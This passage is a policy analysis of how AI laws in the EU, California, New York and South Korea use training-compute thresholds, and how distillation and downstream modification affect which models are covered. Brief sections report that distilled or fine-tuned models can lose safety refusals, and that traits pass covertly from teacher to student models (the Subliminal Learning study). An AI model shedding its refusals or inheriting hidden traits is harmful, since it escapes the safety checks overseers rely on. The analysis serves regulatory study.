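The EU gives the most detailed instructions. A provider must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. If it generates 100 private samples of training text and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. This can add a lot to the total, since Epoch AI estimates that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model. The provider can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, generating publicly accessible synthetic data, and training a teacher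 model for distillation.

These instructions apply only to the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to changing the model's weights. A small model could therefore learn from text that took a lot of computation to generate without that computation counting towards its classification.

When a provider merges several models by combining their weights, it must count the compute that went into training them, but the Commission's instructions leave unclear whether to count a shared base model more than once. Suppose a provider trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, fine-tunes two copies with 2 × 10^23 FLOP each, and averages their weights. The total is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP if it counts the base model once, but 16.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the threshold, if it counts the base model for each copy. Counting it once makes more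 sense because the computation took place only once.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. New York's law uses the same words.

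The compute used in successive updates therefore adds up. If a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then makes four updates of 10^25 each, the fourth takes the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and makes it a frontier model. The total never falls, even if the company prunes the model heavily.

The definition leaves unclear which modifications are "material". The word "other" suggests that fine-tuning always counts, but a company might argue that a trivial amount does not. It is also unclear whether generating training data is part of the "training run", or whether reinforcement learning includes the separate model that scores the answers. A company near the threshold could reach different totals depending on how it answers these questions.

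It is harder to tell whether a company is covered when it fine-tunes another company's model. Suppose a hospital software firm uses 10^21 operations to adapt an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. The combined total makes the result a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the firm has used only a tiny fraction of that. Counting only the firm's own computing would exempt it, which fits the legislature's stated aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. But the same definition refers back to the rule that includes the original training run, so the text could also be read to cover the firm. The EU has a separate one-third rule for modifications by other companies.

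South Korea's draft notice counts all computation related to training, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning, but lets companies exclude work that did not materially improve performance. BSA objects that the draft does not define a material contribution. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, but a company may not know which steps helped until it has compared the model with and without them. This undermines one of the main reasons for using compute, that a company can calculate it in advance.

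### The case for keeping compute thresholds

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* and other defenses of the threshold treat training compute as a first filter. Epoch AI's article also says that compute could identify which models deserve closer study without predicting exactly what they can do. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present.

The criteria for California's annual review also favour compute thresholds over capability tests. The Department of Technology must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

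The argument is strongest for companies at the frontier. Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing first in the models trained with the most compute. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023. If the largest training runs have grown fourfold a year since then, those of 2026 use more than ten times the 10^26 threshold, and no plausible mistake in the counting rules would put such a model below it.

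Rough outside estimates put GPT-4o's training compute at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and another 10% would still leave o1 below 5 × 10^25. On these estimates, o1 would have exceeded the EU's threshold but not the American one, even though it introduced a new way of training. A threshold that is only slightly too high can therefore miss a model when regulators most need a warning.

Fixed thresholds also catch more and more models that are no longer advanced. With the training compute of the largest models growing fourfold a year, a model that was the largest when it was trained at 10^25 FLOP has one-sixteenth of the compute of the largest new models two years later. The EU's rebuttal procedure can correct this, since the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. SB 53 has no such procedure, so California depends on its legislature to update the definition.

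### The case against

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that fixed thresholds won't work because the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly. DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports this. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning added about a fifth of that. The total, roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, is less than half of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about 4% of California's.

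This additional training raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, from 10% to 71%. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP by the same formula, well above the EU's threshold, but DeepSeek measured its score on the same test at 23%. A mathematics score doesn't measure danger, and Llama may be better at other things. Still, a threshold meant to select the most capable models would have selected the one that scored lower on this test.

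Thresholds can reasonably be defended as an early warning. R1-Zero appeared four months after OpenAI first released o1, so EU regulators had already had a chance to study the new abilities in a model above the threshold. Thresholds are much less useful for controlling risk, because a company that later reproduces those abilities below the threshold has no duty to test its model or reduce the dangers. California's legislature recognised this gap in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation.

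The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He argued that the effect of using more computation to produce answers depends on where companies use it. If they use it mainly to serve customers, a modest model can become highly capable without crossing any threshold, and rules based on training compute stop working. If they use it mainly within training, the consequences are less clear. SB 53 and the EU's rules also treat these uses differently. Both count the computation a model uses to write millions of practice solutions during reinforcement learning, but neither counts the same work done for a customer.

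Some critics would abandon compute thresholds altogether. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, calls compute an unreliable predictor of risk and recommends that South Korea's AI safety institute test systems after their release. Such tests would measure real performance, including the effects of tools and longer reasoning. But they would come too late to determine what a company should do before release, and the institute would still have to choose which of thousands of systems to test first. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI instead of individual models. That would avoid disputes over which computation belongs to which model, although a small company with an efficient model might still escape regulation.

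South Korea may be the first country to formally reconsider the threshold. Its science ministry set up a group in March 2026 to review the AI Basic Act, and BSA, a member, expects the group to examine whether cumulative compute is still an appropriate criterion.

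## Does a rule still apply when a model's abilities are distilled into another model?

A rule with a compute threshold often stops applying when one model (the teacher) is distilled into another (the student). Lawmakers count the computation used to train the student, which can be less than a hundredth of what the teacher needed, and mostly ignore the teacher's training. In 2025, New York passed a clause to close this gap but removed it before it took effect. A bill in Congress covers how foreign companies obtain a teacher's answers for distillation, but not what the student can do.

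### How distillation transfers ability

In the simplest method, a developer collects questions, has the teacher write the answers, and trains the student to predict those answers token by token. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student learns to imitate the reasoning as well.

A developer that controls the teacher can also use the probabilities behind each word. Suppose a teacher is completing "Take the tablets with…" and gives "food" a probability of 70%, "water" 25% and "milk" 5%. The written answer contains only "food", but the probabilities also tell the student that "water" is a reasonable choice. For each token, training then reduces

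L = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. L is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Customers of a closed model usually get only the text, so they learn less from each answer than the model's owner could.

Companies distil their own models mainly to save money. Replacing a 400-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter student cuts the computation for each token fiftyfold. At 16 bits per weight, the student takes up 16 gigabytes instead of 800. Google used distillation to train all its open-weight Gemma 3 models in 2025, and Alibaba used it for its smaller Qwen3 models. Even *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a warning from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, recognises distillation itself as legitimate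 and useful.

### How much ability does the student keep?

In January 2025, DeepSeek published results for several smaller open-weight models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of its reasoning model R1. The table gives the scores it reported on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
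|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion parameters, 37 billion active) | 80% | 72% | 66% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 73% | 62% | 57% |
| Student with 7 billion parameters | 56% | 49% | 38% |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 29% | 34% | 17% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored about 70% as high as its teacher, R1, in mathematics and science, but less than 60% as high in programming. Some of this ability came from the students' earlier training on trillions of tokens. To see what distillation added, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning instead of distillation. It scored 47% in mathematics, while the distilled model of the same size scored 73%.

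Alibaba compared distillation with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model. Distillation took 1,800 chip-hours and brought the model to 74% on a mathematics test, while reinforcement learning took almost 18,000 chip-hours and brought it to 68% on the same test. Neither figure includes the chip-hours used to make the teacher. Pat Harrigan, a Republican member of Congress, told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that rivals can follow American companies for 5 to 10% of the spending. His estimate is for whole companies, so Alibaba's similar ratio for one stage of training doesn't confirm it.

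Google's distilled Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters was trained on 4 trillion tokens, which took about 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. Google described it as competitive with its earlier 27-billion-parameter model, which took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Distillation accounts for only part of the improvement, since Google had also improved the later stages of training.

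### What may be lost on the way

A student model learns the teacher's safety behaviour only to the extent that its training examples show it. A collection of solved mathematics and programming problems contains few refusals of dangerous requests, so a student can learn the skills without learning to refuse. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, lists this loss of guardrails among the main dangers of distillation by foreign rivals. A company that distils its own product can add safety training to the student, and has commercial reasons to do so. But it has to test the student to know whether that training worked, because the teacher's test results are for a different model.

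Some traits pass to the student unintentionally. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a teacher model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, provided both models had started from the same base model. Checking the training text for unwanted content therefore doesn't guarantee that the student won't inherit the teacher's faults.

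The teacher's watermark doesn't carry over to the student in a usable form. The software that picks the teacher's words adds the mark, and the student runs without that software. Training on watermarked text can leave faint statistical traces in the student's output, but they can't replace a mark that a detector can find in a single answer, so the student's provider has to add its own.

Documentation is also easy to lose. The teacher's documentation describes its data, tests and known weaknesses, but the student's weights contain no label identifying the teacher. A company that builds a product on the student may never learn where the student's abilities came from unless the developer discloses it.

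### What the EU counts

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, this takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. The company then uses the teacher to generate a trillion tokens and trains an 8-billion-parameter student on them from scratch. Training the student takes 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^12, or 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below every threshold and 1/750 of the compute used to train the teacher.

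At two operations per parameter per token, the teacher also used 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^12, or 8 × 10^23, FLOP to generate the trillion tokens. This is almost 17 times as much as training the student took. Generating the tokens and training the student together took about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above 10^23. The total would exceed 10^25 only if it also included the teacher's own training.

Which of these amounts count depends on the threshold, under the annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines:

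| Computation | Amount in FLOP | Counts towards 10^23? | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 | Yes | Yes |
| Writing the training text | 8 × 10^23 | No | Yes, unless the text is publicly accessible |
| Training the teacher | 3.6 × 10^25 | No | No |
| Total for the student | | 4.8 × 10^22 | 8.5 × 10^23 |

The student is below both thresholds because the lower one counts only computation that directly updates the student's weights and the higher one leaves out the teacher's training.

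The company may still have the duties of a general-purpose model provider, because a good student of a very capable teacher might be versatile enough to qualify despite its low compute count. Recital 98 of the AI Act supports this by describing models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without relying on the 10^25 FLOP presumption. Both routes require someone to assess the student's capabilities, which the compute count was supposed to make unnecessary initially.

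Small changes in method can change the student's total. The computation used to generate discarded answers also counts, so keeping only the best one in ten raises the total to about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and keeping one in thirteen raises it above 10^25. But if the company publishes the text, the computation used to generate it no longer counts, because the Commission reasons that it may be impossible to distinguish such text from other public data.

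The rule is less clear when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, because the teacher processes the training text as part of calculating each update to the student. A regulator could argue that this computation contributes directly to the updates and so counts towards 10^23. On that reading, the student in the example would cross the lower threshold, but one trained on the same teacher's written answers would not.

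Another common method is to prune the teacher and then use distillation to repair the damage. Under the guidelines, providers should include the computation behind any existing weights they build on, which suggests counting the teacher's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But the guidelines also exclude a parent model's training, even where the parent and the student are the same model. The Commission doesn't explain which rule prevails. If the teacher's computation is included, a pruned student could have a count about 43 times higher than a student of the same size trained from scratch.

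Counting the compute used to generate training text adds little to the total for distillation as companies often practise it. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would come to 4 billion tokens if they averaged 5,000 tokens each. A model of R1's size would need about 3 × 10^20 FLOP to generate them, and training the 7-billion-parameter student on them once would take less than 2 × 10^20. Both amounts are far below either threshold. Most of the student's total would come from training the model it started from, which the Commission does include for the 10^25 test.

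### Should the teacher's training count?

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that a rule should still apply after distillation. They want regulators to count everything a developer spends on a project, including on teacher models, generated data and discarded versions of the model. Otherwise, they argue, a company can move most of its computation into whatever category the rules exempt. In the example, their method gives about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP if the company trained the teacher itself and kept it private.

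Their example is DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure leaves out the cost of R1, a model that helped train V3. But R1 was built on V3's base model, so adding the full cost of each model to the other would count the same computation twice. Any rule that counts teacher models toward a model's total needs a way to prevent this.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published narrower guidelines in 2024. As Casper and colleagues describe them, the guidelines count only end-to-end training, leave out discarded branches and repeated calculations, and let the method vary with the context. In the example, they would presumably give 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute used for the student's own training. The Commission's position is in between. Like the Forum, it leaves out repeated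 calculations, but it includes private training text and even the samples that the developer threw away.

Casper and colleagues would exempt open resources that a developer gets free from someone else. If the company had downloaded its teacher, it would count only the compute used to generate the text and train the student, a total of 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Their reasons are that records of how others made an open model are often poor and that anyone can already use such a model. To stop companies from publishing a half-finished model just to exempt it, they suggest that regulators could still count resources the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months.

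Under this exemption, the count measures the compute the developer used rather than what the student can do. Two identical students could have totals that differ by a factor of 43 because one company trained its teacher and the other downloaded it. Counting teachers also makes the rule too broad. A company might distil the same teacher into a tiny model that only sorts email, and that model's total would start at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

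A company that buys answers from a closed model doesn't know how many parameters that model has, so it can't calculate exactly how much computation the answers took. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates, set out in an itemised report that regulators can audit. They also propose a separate threshold for cost, because the company can tell from its invoice exactly what it paid for the answers.

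### New York's distillation clause

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if the computation used to make it cost more than $5 million, regardless of how many operations that took.

The $5 million floor would have excluded most small students. If a chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 50% of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, training the 8-billion-parameter student in the example would cost about $54,000. Training a student with 60 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 5.4 × 10^24 operations, about 5% of the main threshold, and cost about $6 million. The clause would have covered that student if its teacher was a frontier model. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed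 dollar floor exempts larger and larger students.

The clause had other limits. It covered supervised training of a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a company could argue that its smaller model was not capable enough to count, or that it had used reinforcement learning instead. The Act's duties also fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models. A small company that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have made a frontier model without becoming subject to those duties. The clause was mainly a way to keep the largest companies' cheaper models under the same rules as their flagship models.

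The amendment that the governor signed on 27 March 2026 removed the clause along with the rest of the original definition. The governor gave two reasons for amending the Act as a whole, its lack of specificity and the wish to align it with California's law, and neither implies that distilled models are safe. Aligning the laws does spare companies from proving how similar a student model is to its teacher.

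New York and California now cover a distilled model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the training of any earlier foundation model that the developer modified, so a pruned copy of a frontier model probably remains covered. A student model trained from scratch on the frontier model's answers is not covered unless "training run" includes generating those answers, which neither law specifies. Even then, a trillion-parameter teacher would have to generate 50 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

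### The American response to foreign distillation

Federal policy now treats distillation as a form of theft. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models through proxies and shared subscriptions. The agencies say this extraction is the core of the companies' development strategy and significantly reduces their costs and development time. In July, a White House official had accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*).

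On 23 April 2026, the White House set out its position in a memorandum, NSTM-4, which imposes no penalties itself. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum commits the administration to sharing information with American AI companies, developing defences with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) would go further. The government would have 180 days to identify foreign entities that had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. It would publish their names, and officials would vote on whether to restrict exports to entities identified in later assessments. The president could also freeze their property in the United States. Just Security defends leaving this to the president's discretion, arguing that a threat the government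 can withdraw gives it bargaining power.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the model theft bill by 43 votes to none on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). In June, the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The House passed the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB8800*, but it may not have adopted Huizenga's amendment. The model theft bill was apparently still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the federal government to pass it.

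The government may not need the bill to act against particular companies. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the US policy think tank IAPS, points to existing export restrictions and a 2022 law on intellectual property theft.

### The dispute over terms of service

H.R. 8283 defines an extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The person must get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms of service that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to develop another model. The bill expressly excludes training that complies with the terms.

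Maldonado objects that these terms are private contracts, which differ between companies, change often, and forbid many things that pose little danger. Suppose a Canadian company uses its own paid account to collect a few thousand answers and trains a small customer-service model on them. If the terms allow this in March but forbid it from April, the same work becomes an attack. The company would then be an "entity of concern" even if it had no connection to China or Russia, because the bill's definition includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack.

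The bill has no minimum scale, and the number of queries matters only as evidence of what the person intended to do with the answers. Supporters can reply that the sanctions are optional and that the government would be unlikely to spend time on a customer-service model. NSTM-4 is aimed at "industrial-scale" campaigns, which supports that reply.

Maldonado would instead require both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities. She also wants explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing, and a public summary of the evidence against each listed entity. Her definition is better suited to sanctions because it describes conduct that a government can condemn whatever a company's contract says. It would not cover a large campaign run through honestly registered accounts, so companies would have to respond to one by closing the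 accounts or suing.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan bill from October, leaves the definition of distillation attacks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would write voluntary guidance on defending against them. Johnson reports that the agency would first have to distinguish these attacks from the ordinary sharing around open models.

None of these proposals would restore a safety duty that distillation had removed. H.R. 8283 wouldn't apply to an American company that distils its own model into one below a threshold, since the company is neither foreign nor unauthorised. The bill would also be hard to apply to later generations of student models. If a listed company publishes its student model's weights, another developer can download them and distil the abilities again without querying the American model. Just Security cites an analysis that finds abilities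 already spreading between Chinese laboratories through published techniques and open-weight releases, channels that sanctions on individual companies cannot easily block.

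## When does a modified model become a new model in law?

When one company modifies another company's model, the original documentation and test results may no longer describe the version people use. The law then needs a rule for deciding whether that version is an altered copy of the old model or a new model for which a different company is responsible. In the EU, the answer determines who must document the change, summarise the new training data and, for the most capable models, repeat the safety tests and report serious incidents. This has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

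In the EU, whether a modified model counts as a new one depends mainly on who changed it and how much compute they used. If an outside company uses less than a third of the original training compute, it normally doesn't become the provider of a new model. Nearly all fine-tuning falls below that threshold, including fine-tuning that makes a model more dangerous.

### The lifecycle of a model

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run. Everything that the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, does to the model after that belongs to the same lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

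A provider that fine-tunes its own model never creates a new one, however much compute it uses. It must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing the risks. The provider stays responsible even for changes far too small to make an outside company a provider. The AI Office's April draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), had proposed that large enough changes by the same company would produce a distinct model. The final text applies the compute test only to outside companies, as the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out.

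The lifecycle also affects deadlines. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that deadline throughout a model's lifecycle. A company that keeps improving an old model can apparently keep the later deadline, while a competitor that released a newly pre-trained model in September 2025 had to comply at once.

Different rules apply to a downstream modifier, a person or company that changes a model someone else has placed on the market. It isn't always obvious who made the change. If a hospital uploads clinical notes and the model's maker runs the fine-tuning on its own servers, both have taken part in the change. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, so the maker might remain responsible for the hospital's version. If the hospital downloaded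 the weights and ran the same training itself, it would be a downstream modifier.

### The one-third rule

A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if its work leads to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Because this is hard to judge, the European Commission adds an indicative criterion that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

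Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this takes 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A firm that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million English words, uses 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 1/50,000 of the threshold. Quantizing the model afterwards uses almost no training compute, so quantization alone cannot cross the threshold even if it changes the model's answers.

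For ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, the rule is really about data. If D is the number of original training tokens and D′ the number of new ones, the ratio of the two compute figures is

6ND′ / 6ND = D′ / D

The number of parameters, N, cancels out, so a modifier crosses the threshold when its new data exceeds a third of the original data, whatever the size of the model. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly because a fixed one would be easier to cross with a large model than with a small one. But the threshold still depends on how much data the original maker used. If the maker had trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on only 1 trillion tokens, a modifier would cross the threshold after about 330 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion.

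If modifiers cannot reasonably be expected to know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The table shows what each version of the rule means for the example, with costs assuming $2 per chip-hour, as in the distillation example.

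| | Compute in FLOP | New training tokens | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's fine-tuning | 4.8 × 10^18 | 100 million | $5 |
| Line in the April 2025 draft | 3 × 10^21 | 63 billion | $3,400 |
| Final line, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 690 billion | $37,000 |
| Final line, original compute known | 2.4 × 10^23 | 5 trillion | $270,000 |

The substitute values usually make the rule stricter, because most general-purpose models took more compute to train than the minimum on which those values are based. If two firms made the same change to similar models, only one might become a provider, because the maker of its model had kept the training data secret.

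The draft set fixed thresholds of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for general-purpose models and 3 × 10^24 for those with systemic risk. In the example, the final threshold is 80 times higher than the draft's. The AI Office expected few modifications to reach even the draft thresholds, and it assumed that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk.

The rule does not appear to have changed in 2026. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, still relied on the 2025 guidelines in June. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives dates in April and July 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models, but it describes the 2025 threshold.

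A modifier that crosses the threshold and puts its version on the EU market has to document only the modification. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data used in the modification. The duties are much heavier if the original model posed systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has the most advanced capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for its version.

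### Several small changes in a row

The Commission's section on downstream modifiers has no rule for adding up changes by different companies. Suppose three firms, one after another, train the 8-billion-parameter model further, using 2 × 10^23 FLOP each. Their combined 6 × 10^23 FLOP is 83% of the original training compute and two and a half times the one-third threshold. But none of them becomes a provider under the one-third rule, because each stayed below the threshold. If the later firms treat the model they received as the "original", the threshold rises at each step, because the earlier firms' compute is included in the total.

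A model's original provider doesn't have to track changes made by independent companies, because those changes fall outside its lifecycle duties. Its documentation may therefore be three versions out of date.

Adding up the compute would solve the problem for these three firms, but not for most chains of modifications. A thousand fine-tunings of 100 million tokens each would together use 2% of the compute needed to reach the threshold. A modification that uses little compute can still matter because of what the new data teaches the model, which a running total of compute wouldn't measure.

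The draft added the original model's compute to the modification's in one case. If the original was below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk and the modification took the total above it, the modifier would have taken on the systemic-risk duties. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the company normally doesn't become a provider under the final rule because it added less than a third of the original compute. This can happen when the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to train.

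In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg had welcomed the combined test because it stopped companies from avoiding the duties by splitting development among themselves. Without the test, the Commission would have to show that the modification caused a significant change, or designate the model as posing systemic risk.

### Comparing what the models do

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed testing altered models against the originals. They describe how to do this by comparing either the models' broad capability profiles or their answers to individual questions.

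A capability profile is a list of scores, one for each of four broad cognitive domains. The researchers recommend measuring the distance between two profiles with the L1 distance:

d(O, A) = |O₁ − A₁| + |O₂ − A₂| + |O₃ − A₃| + |O₄ − A₄|

Here O₁ to O₄ are the original model's scores and A₁ to A₄ are the altered model's. Suppose the original model's scores are 3, 4, 2 and 5. One company raises the first score to 4, and a second company then raises the third score to 3. Each change has an L1 distance of 1, and the L1 distance between the original and the final model is 2, the sum of the two steps. The straight-line distance between them would be about 1.4, and the largest single difference would be 1, the same as after the first company's change alone.

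Adding the distances would let a regulator track a chain of modifications even if each company had measured only its own step. The sum equals the overall distance when the changes affect different abilities or move the same ability in the same direction. If the second company reverses the first company's change, the steps still add up to 2 but the overall distance is zero. The regulator would need to compare the latest model with the original to see that nothing had changed.

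For individual answers, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA). Both models take the same multiple-choice test, and the measure compares the probabilities they give to each option. In simplified form,

CAPA = (o − e) / (1 − e)

where o is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. A score of 1 means that both models are certain of the same answer every time, and 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would.

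The adjustment matters because two accurate models will often agree just because both are right. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, with four options per question, and are always certain of their answers. By chance, both would be right 64% of the time and would pick the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so e is about 0.653. If they agree on only 60 questions, CAPA is (0.6 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about −0.15.

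The two measures can lead to different conclusions about whether a model has changed. The first row of the table applies that example to a model and its altered version, which get different but equally difficult questions right. In the second row, the altered version gives the same answers as the original except on the five hardest questions, which it now gets right.

| Change | Accuracy before and after | Same answer | CAPA | Capability profile |
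|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions right, equal difficulty | 80%, 80% | 60 of 100 | −0.15 | Unchanged |
| Five hardest questions now right | 60%, 65% | 95 of 100 | 0.91 | Higher |

CAPA clearly detects the first change, but the capability profile does not. The second change barely lowers CAPA, even though a regulator may especially want to know that a model can solve a new level of problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because the law defines general-purpose models by their wide range of abilities. CAPA depends more on the choice of test, so it is better suited to looking for change in a single field.

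Both measures could miss a change in a model's propensities, or behavioural tendencies. A model that keeps all its skills but stops refusing dangerous requests has the same capability profile as before, and CAPA will show a difference only if the test includes such requests. The researchers suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave this for future work. The addition seems essential if the comparison is to decide who must manage systemic risk.

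Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either measure. They consider the choice a policy decision, and they lacked data on how many modified models would count as new under each possible threshold. A threshold of zero wouldn't work, because even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question.

They also propose experiments to test whether cheaper proxies can predict behavioural change. Researchers could, for example, quantize several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits, measure how much each model's behavioural profile changes, and check whether the number of bits predicts the size of the change. They would need separate experiments for other ways of modifying a model, and probably separate thresholds for adding and removing abilities, because removing a skill is much easier than adding one. Until someone runs these experiments, a small firm would have to run a full set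 of tests to learn whether it had made a new model.

### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act already has a test based on effects for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then needs a new assessment, and if an outside company made the change, that company becomes the provider.

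This test does not depend on compute. If a clinic quantizes a high-risk diagnostic system to run it on cheaper computers, and its accuracy falls below the required level, the change is a substantial modification unless the original assessment covered it. Yet quantization could never use enough compute to reach the one-third threshold for general-purpose models.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider described and assessed them in the initial assessment. CERRE notes that this gives providers a strategic choice, because a broad assessment leaves more room for later updates. But the changes must stay within the limits the provider assessed, and the effects of fine-tuning are so hard to bound in advance that a very broad plan should make a regulator suspicious.

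CERRE's examples show how much judgement the test requires. An employer may retrain a recruitment tool every year on its latest applications, and this seemingly routine maintenance can change how the tool's accuracy differs between demographic groups. The vendor may also replace the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one. Whether either change is substantial depends on its effects and on what the original assessment covered.

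A planned update to one system can also disrupt another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' surgical risk and a second uses the scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. If the first vendor recalibrates the scores, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Considered separately, neither system has undergone a substantial modification, but the risk to patients has changed.

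To deal with gradual drift, CERRE suggests checking periodically whether minor updates have added up to a substantial change, though it warns that this would add to companies' compliance work. Such a check would suit general-purpose models better than a running total of compute, because a regulator could compare the current version's behaviour with that of the last documented version.

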